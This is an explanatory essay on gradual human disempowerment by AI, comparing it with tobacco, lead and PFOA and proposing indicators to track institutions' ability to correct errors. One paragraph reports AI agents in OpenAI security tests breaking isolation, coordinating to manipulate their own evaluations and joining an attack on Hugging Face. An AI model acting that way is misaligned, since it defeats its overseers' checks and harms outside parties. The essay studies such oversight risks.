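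If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. They can still vote, shop and argue, but a government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what they vote for, lower wages make them less important as customers, and AI may write and select most of what they read. AI may also make existing faults worse. For instance, if a company already profits from keeping people hooked, AI may help it do so more efficiently.

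Each step can be reasonable for whoever takes it, since a firm that keeps its staff while rivals automate may go bankrupt. The three losses also reinforce each other. If voters ask their government to protect human jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of those profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion. If they win looser rules, they can automate more and have even more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could lose their influence permanently even if no AI system tries to seize power.

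Oil states are a partial precedent. Some governments that live on oil revenue largely ignore their citizens, but Norway, a democracy long before it found oil, still responds to its citizens. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a government gains a new source of income, though Norway also still taxes and employs its people.

The most speculative step in the argument is that AI will replace people across most work instead of helping them do it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even human-level AI need not lead to a bureaucracy without humans. People might also keep their income by taxing AI companies or owning shares in them. That would help only while the law protects those taxes and shares, and maintaining that protection takes political influence.

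People may lose influence even if AI does not fully replace them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, human influence could shrink even though every team still includes a person.

### What it would mean for the watchdogs

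The same dependence on people sustains science, the press and the courts. Taxpayers fund much of the research that companies would not pay for, readers and donors keep newsrooms open, and a court order matters only if officials enforce it. A government that needed its citizens less would have less reason to pay for studies of what was harming them.

These institutions also depend on people inside the organisations they investigate. Merrell Williams was able to copy the tobacco papers because a law firm had hired him as a paralegal to read them. A company whose AI agents sorted such files would employ fewer people who could leak them. However, AI agents work largely in text, so they leave transcripts of matters that employees could settle in an unrecorded conversation. A court could order the company to hand over those transcripts if it had kept them and someone had grounds to sue.

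In courts, AI could also weaken the duty to give reasons. Hartzog and Silbey warn that building AI into legal decisions will destroy this form of accountability, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell. That is too strong, since lawyers have so far caught some of the errors in AI-drafted rulings. But these corrections depended on a judge still being there to withdraw the ruling and explain what had gone wrong.

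### The case for correcting AI by trial and error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think societies can handle AI much as they handled electricity. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI changes society only when organisations put it to use, which requires new habits, contracts, training and laws. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work.

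A slow process offers many chances to intervene. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion essay, adds that nobody can predict most of the social effects. Institutions should therefore be able to react to surprises, including diffuse ones, instead of trying to prevent every harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the claim that competition forces everyone to automate. Competition once drove American steamboat operators, mine owners, meatpackers and clothing manufacturers to neglect safety. Regulation made all the companies in an industry bear the cost of safety, so careful firms no longer lost out to careless ones. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it,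 partly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to make business sense.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call for dramatic institutional change, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace. They call resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. The 2025 essay's proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reports of harm, protection for whistleblowers and support for the free press. These measures would strengthen the watchdogs even if gradual disempowerment never happened, which is a good reason to start with them.

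Some evidence suggests that people are still necessary. Kapoor and colleagues report that in a first trial of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. This suggests that AI cannot yet replace scientists, but it is weak evidence about whether it could in the 2030s.

Gradual disempowerment would be more like the harms of social media than like car crashes, so the comparison with cars helps less than it seems to. A crash is immediate, and investigators can usually find its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast this with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm and regulators have been slow. Markets would not necessarily prevent gradual disempowerment either. They discourage AI that makes mistakes customers notice, but a system that does exactly what its owner wants and makes a thousand employees unnecessary is a commercial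 success.

Independent science, journalism and courts took about forty years to deal with earlier harms. If AI spread through society over forty years and these institutions worked at the same speed, they would finish after the change was complete. Trial and error therefore requires both slow adoption and faster institutions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

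### How it compares with tobacco, lead and PFOA

| | Tobacco | Leaded petrol | PFOA | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable exposure | Cigarettes a day | Lead in blood and teeth | PFOA in blood | AI use, but not influence itself |
| Comparison group | A few non-smokers, then lighter smokers | Ancient remains, less exposed children | Less exposed residents | Slower adopters, for a while |
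| Identifiable victims | Patients | Poisoned workers, but few children | Some residents near the plant | Few |
| A law to sue under | Yes, with little success for decades | Mainly regulation | Yes | Only for parts of the harm |
| Internal records | Millions of pages | Company and government letters | About 110,000 pages | Scattered among many organisations |
| Cheap substitute | Not smoking, but nicotine is addictive | Other fuels and additives | GenX, with its own risks | People, who often cost more |
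| Weakens those who would detect it | Through industry money | Through industry money, and slightly through lead itself | Through secrecy | Possibly, without anyone intending it |

Researchers can measure how much people use AI, but use is a poor guide to lost influence. A minister who drafts letters with a chatbot may lose no power. Someone else may never have used AI but depend on a fully automated benefits office. *Who's in Charge?* likewise does not treat all deference to AI as disempowering. A better measure would be how often decisions change when the people affected object. Researchers studying lead also had to measure first the exposure and then the harm.

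If adoption takes decades, researchers can compare early and late adopters, much as the C8 Science Panel compared residents with more and less PFOA in their blood. But if competition is as fierce as Kulveit and colleagues fear, most late adopters will disappear. The survivors may be unusual businesses, such as workshops that sell handmade furniture, and so make a bad comparison group. Tobacco researchers had a similar shortage of non-smokers, but they still identified the harm from smoking by comparing heavy smokers with light ones.

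Institutions can sometimes correct a harm that has no identifiable victims. The United States removed lead from petrol even though hardly any child knew that it had lowered their IQ by a few points. Identifiable victims matter more in lawsuits and in journalism, where one patient's story can get a government to act after it has ignored statistics.

No court awards damages for having less say in how society works. People can challenge parts of the problem, such as an unexplained refusal of benefits or a merger that gives one company too much power. A regulator could go further under a law like the Clean Air Act, which allowed action before anyone had proved the full harm. But the regulator would have no unit for measuring influence comparable to grams per gallon for lead in petrol.

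Internal records would be less revealing if nobody planned the outcome. A tobacco company's lawyer could write down that the company sold an addictive drug. But if thousands of organisations each replaced a few people with AI for good reasons, none of them would have a memo about the combined effect. One critic, responding to the online version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, finds it more plausible that AI will concentrate power in a few hands than that everyone will lose it. Concentrated power would be easier to investigate, because those who gained it would have files and lawyers could name them as defendants, though they would also have more money to fight back.

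The greatest difference from leaded petrol may be the cost of the substitute. Oil companies could still sell petrol without lead, but the usual substitute for an AI system is a person, who works more slowly and has to be paid. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that countries unable to agree on a pause in AI development would find it far harder to stop firms and each other from using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because accidents mostly hurt the country that adopts AI carelessly, which gives its government a reason to regulate. Their argument is convincing for accidents, but a government has the same reason to prevent a loss of human influence only if it still answers to the people losing that influence.

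### Would this harm disable its own detectors?

Earlier industries also weakened the people who could expose them. Lead companies controlled the research on their additive, and lead exposure probably lowered the IQs of some future scientists and judges by a few points. But the companies had to win over or threaten people one at a time, and some, such as Patterson, resisted. Gradual disempowerment would not require pressuring scientists or reporters, because laboratories and newspapers might stop hiring them once AI was cheaper.

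Whether these institutions could correct the harm would depend on how fast they weakened compared with how long they needed to prove it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in a model that institutions lose 8 per cent of their capacity a year, and also tries rates from 3 to 15 per cent. These rates are not measurements, and the research behind them matches them only loosely. One study the paper cites found that people who relied on AI lost 10 to 15 per cent of a skill per month, which would compound to more than 70 per cent in a year.

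Even so, the range is useful for a simple calculation. Suppose the watchdogs lose a fraction *d* of their capacity each year and nobody reverses the decline. Measured in years of work at today's capacity, all the work they will ever do is

1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + … = 1/*d*.

A fairly small difference in how fast the watchdogs lose capacity can determine whether a correction comes late or never. If their capacity shrinks by 3 per cent a year, all the work they can ever do adds up to about 33 years' worth at today's capacity. A proof that would take 20 years at today's capacity would then take about 30. If their capacity shrinks by 8 per cent a year, the total is only 12.5 years' worth, so they would never finish the same proof.

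AI could also prevent the decline. If capacity would otherwise fall by 8 per cent a year, making the remaining staff about 9 per cent more productive each year would keep it steady. But productivity would have to rise at every step of correction, because faster reading does not help a court whose orders nobody enforces. The calculation also assumes that voters let the decline continue, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

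So far, these institutions can still act against companies that build AI, as Meta's court defeats and settlements in 2026 show. Some newsrooms have lost readers and some agencies have lost experts, but these losses do not show that AI made them miss a slow harm they would otherwise have caught. However, the cases against Meta had plaintiffs, suitable laws and internal records, which may not exist for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues are also mainly concerned with a later stage, when AI has replaced far more people.

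In the OpenAI incident that METR investigated, AI agents interfered directly with a check on them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) recounts that about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. They organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. This shows that the agents being tested can cause a test to fail. But the incident happened quickly and people discovered it, so it is better evidence about sudden failures than about slow ones.

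Acting on the loss of human influence may be harder than noticing it. Researchers described gradual disempowerment while it was still mostly hypothetical, a much earlier stage than the one at which anyone noticed the effects of asbestos. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that people would see it happening and fail to coordinate against it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) puts more weight on detection, because those best placed to see a loss of control may have neither a duty nor a reason to report it. It proposes an international monitoring body with funding independent of the industry. Such a body could supply measurements, but governments would still have to act on them.

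AI might detect some of the damage itself. Caputo suggests that an AI overseer could compare officials' decisions, find inconsistencies and pick out cases for a person to review. Many government decisions now get no review, so this could give citizens more influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that AI with the right aims could make better decisions than selfish or incompetent humans, and that refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake.

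That may be true of many individual decisions. People keep their influence if they can check the results, overrule the system and replace it. If they can't, they depend on having judged its aims correctly at the start and on those aims staying right. An AI overseer also adds little if it shares the blind spots of the system it oversees. For science done by AI agents, Törnberg therefore recommends choosing reviewers run by different operators and recording each one's judgement before it sees the others'. People would keep authority over research priorities and acceptable risks.

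### Were the institutions already failing?

Many of these institutions, including local newspapers, were declining before chatbots arrived. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, which is too early for ChatGPT to be a likely cause. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with the rich or with organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other political scientists dispute how often those groups disagree.

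If Gilens and Page are right, Kulveit and colleagues overestimate how well institutions already serve people. AI might then have less influence to take away, but people would also be less able to defend what remained. The number of reporters was already falling, which makes it harder to tell how much harm AI has caused. A continued fall at the old rate would not by itself show that AI had made things worse. To show that, the decline would have to speed up, and speed up most where AI had replaced the most people or income.

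The cause of a harm hardly matters for some remedies. A town that has lost its newspaper needs a way to pay reporters, whether the paper lost its income to Craigslist or to AI. But if AI is adding to the loss, a fixed subsidy will cover a smaller share of it each year, and the government would also have to address the cause.

### What could be tracked now

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that the erosion of society's ability to correct errors may be the most consequential failure of AI safety. It recommends that every safety review check whether an AI system makes institutions better or worse at correcting their errors. Several measurements could help show this, but a worrying result on any of them could have an innocent explanation, which reviewers would need to rule out.

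| Indicator | Worrying change | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that staff catch | Falls | The planted errors became harder |
| AI decisions that people reverse | Falls towards zero | The AI makes fewer mistakes |
| Quality of work in a yearly test without AI | Falls | New staff or harder cases |
| AI companies' share of funding for research on AI's harms | Rises | Public funding grew too, but more slowly |
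| Time from credible warning to official measurement | Grows | More of the warnings are false |
| Share of tax revenue that comes from work | Falls as AI profits rise | An ageing population or a tax reform |

The rate at which officials reverse an AI system's decisions is most useful alongside the share of deliberately planted errors they catch. If officials reverse fewer decisions but still catch the planted errors, the system has probably improved. If they reverse fewer and also miss the planted errors, they are approving decisions without checking them. With 100 planted errors a year, a fall from 80 caught to 65 would be hard to explain by chance, but a fall from 80 to 75 could easily be chance.

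Introducing a system in randomly chosen offices first, as with the AI tutors, would help show whether AI causes a decline. The hypothesis would gain support if staff in the early offices became worse at finding errors, even counting errors the AI caught, and if complaints about this changed nothing. It would lose support if those offices found more errors, or recovered soon after managers noticed the problem and restored some unassisted work.

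Recovery needs a separate test, because Kulveit and colleagues expect the loss of human influence to be effectively irreversible. An agency could have one team work without AI for six months and measure how long it takes to regain its former standard. If the team recovers within weeks, lost skill is manageable. If it can't recover because the experienced staff have left, the agency should know that before it automates the remaining teams. Even a quick recovery would not show whether people could regain lost political power, which no single office can test.

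Someone outside the agency should choose the planted errors and publish the results, because an agency that has just paid for an AI system has a reason to make its own test easy.
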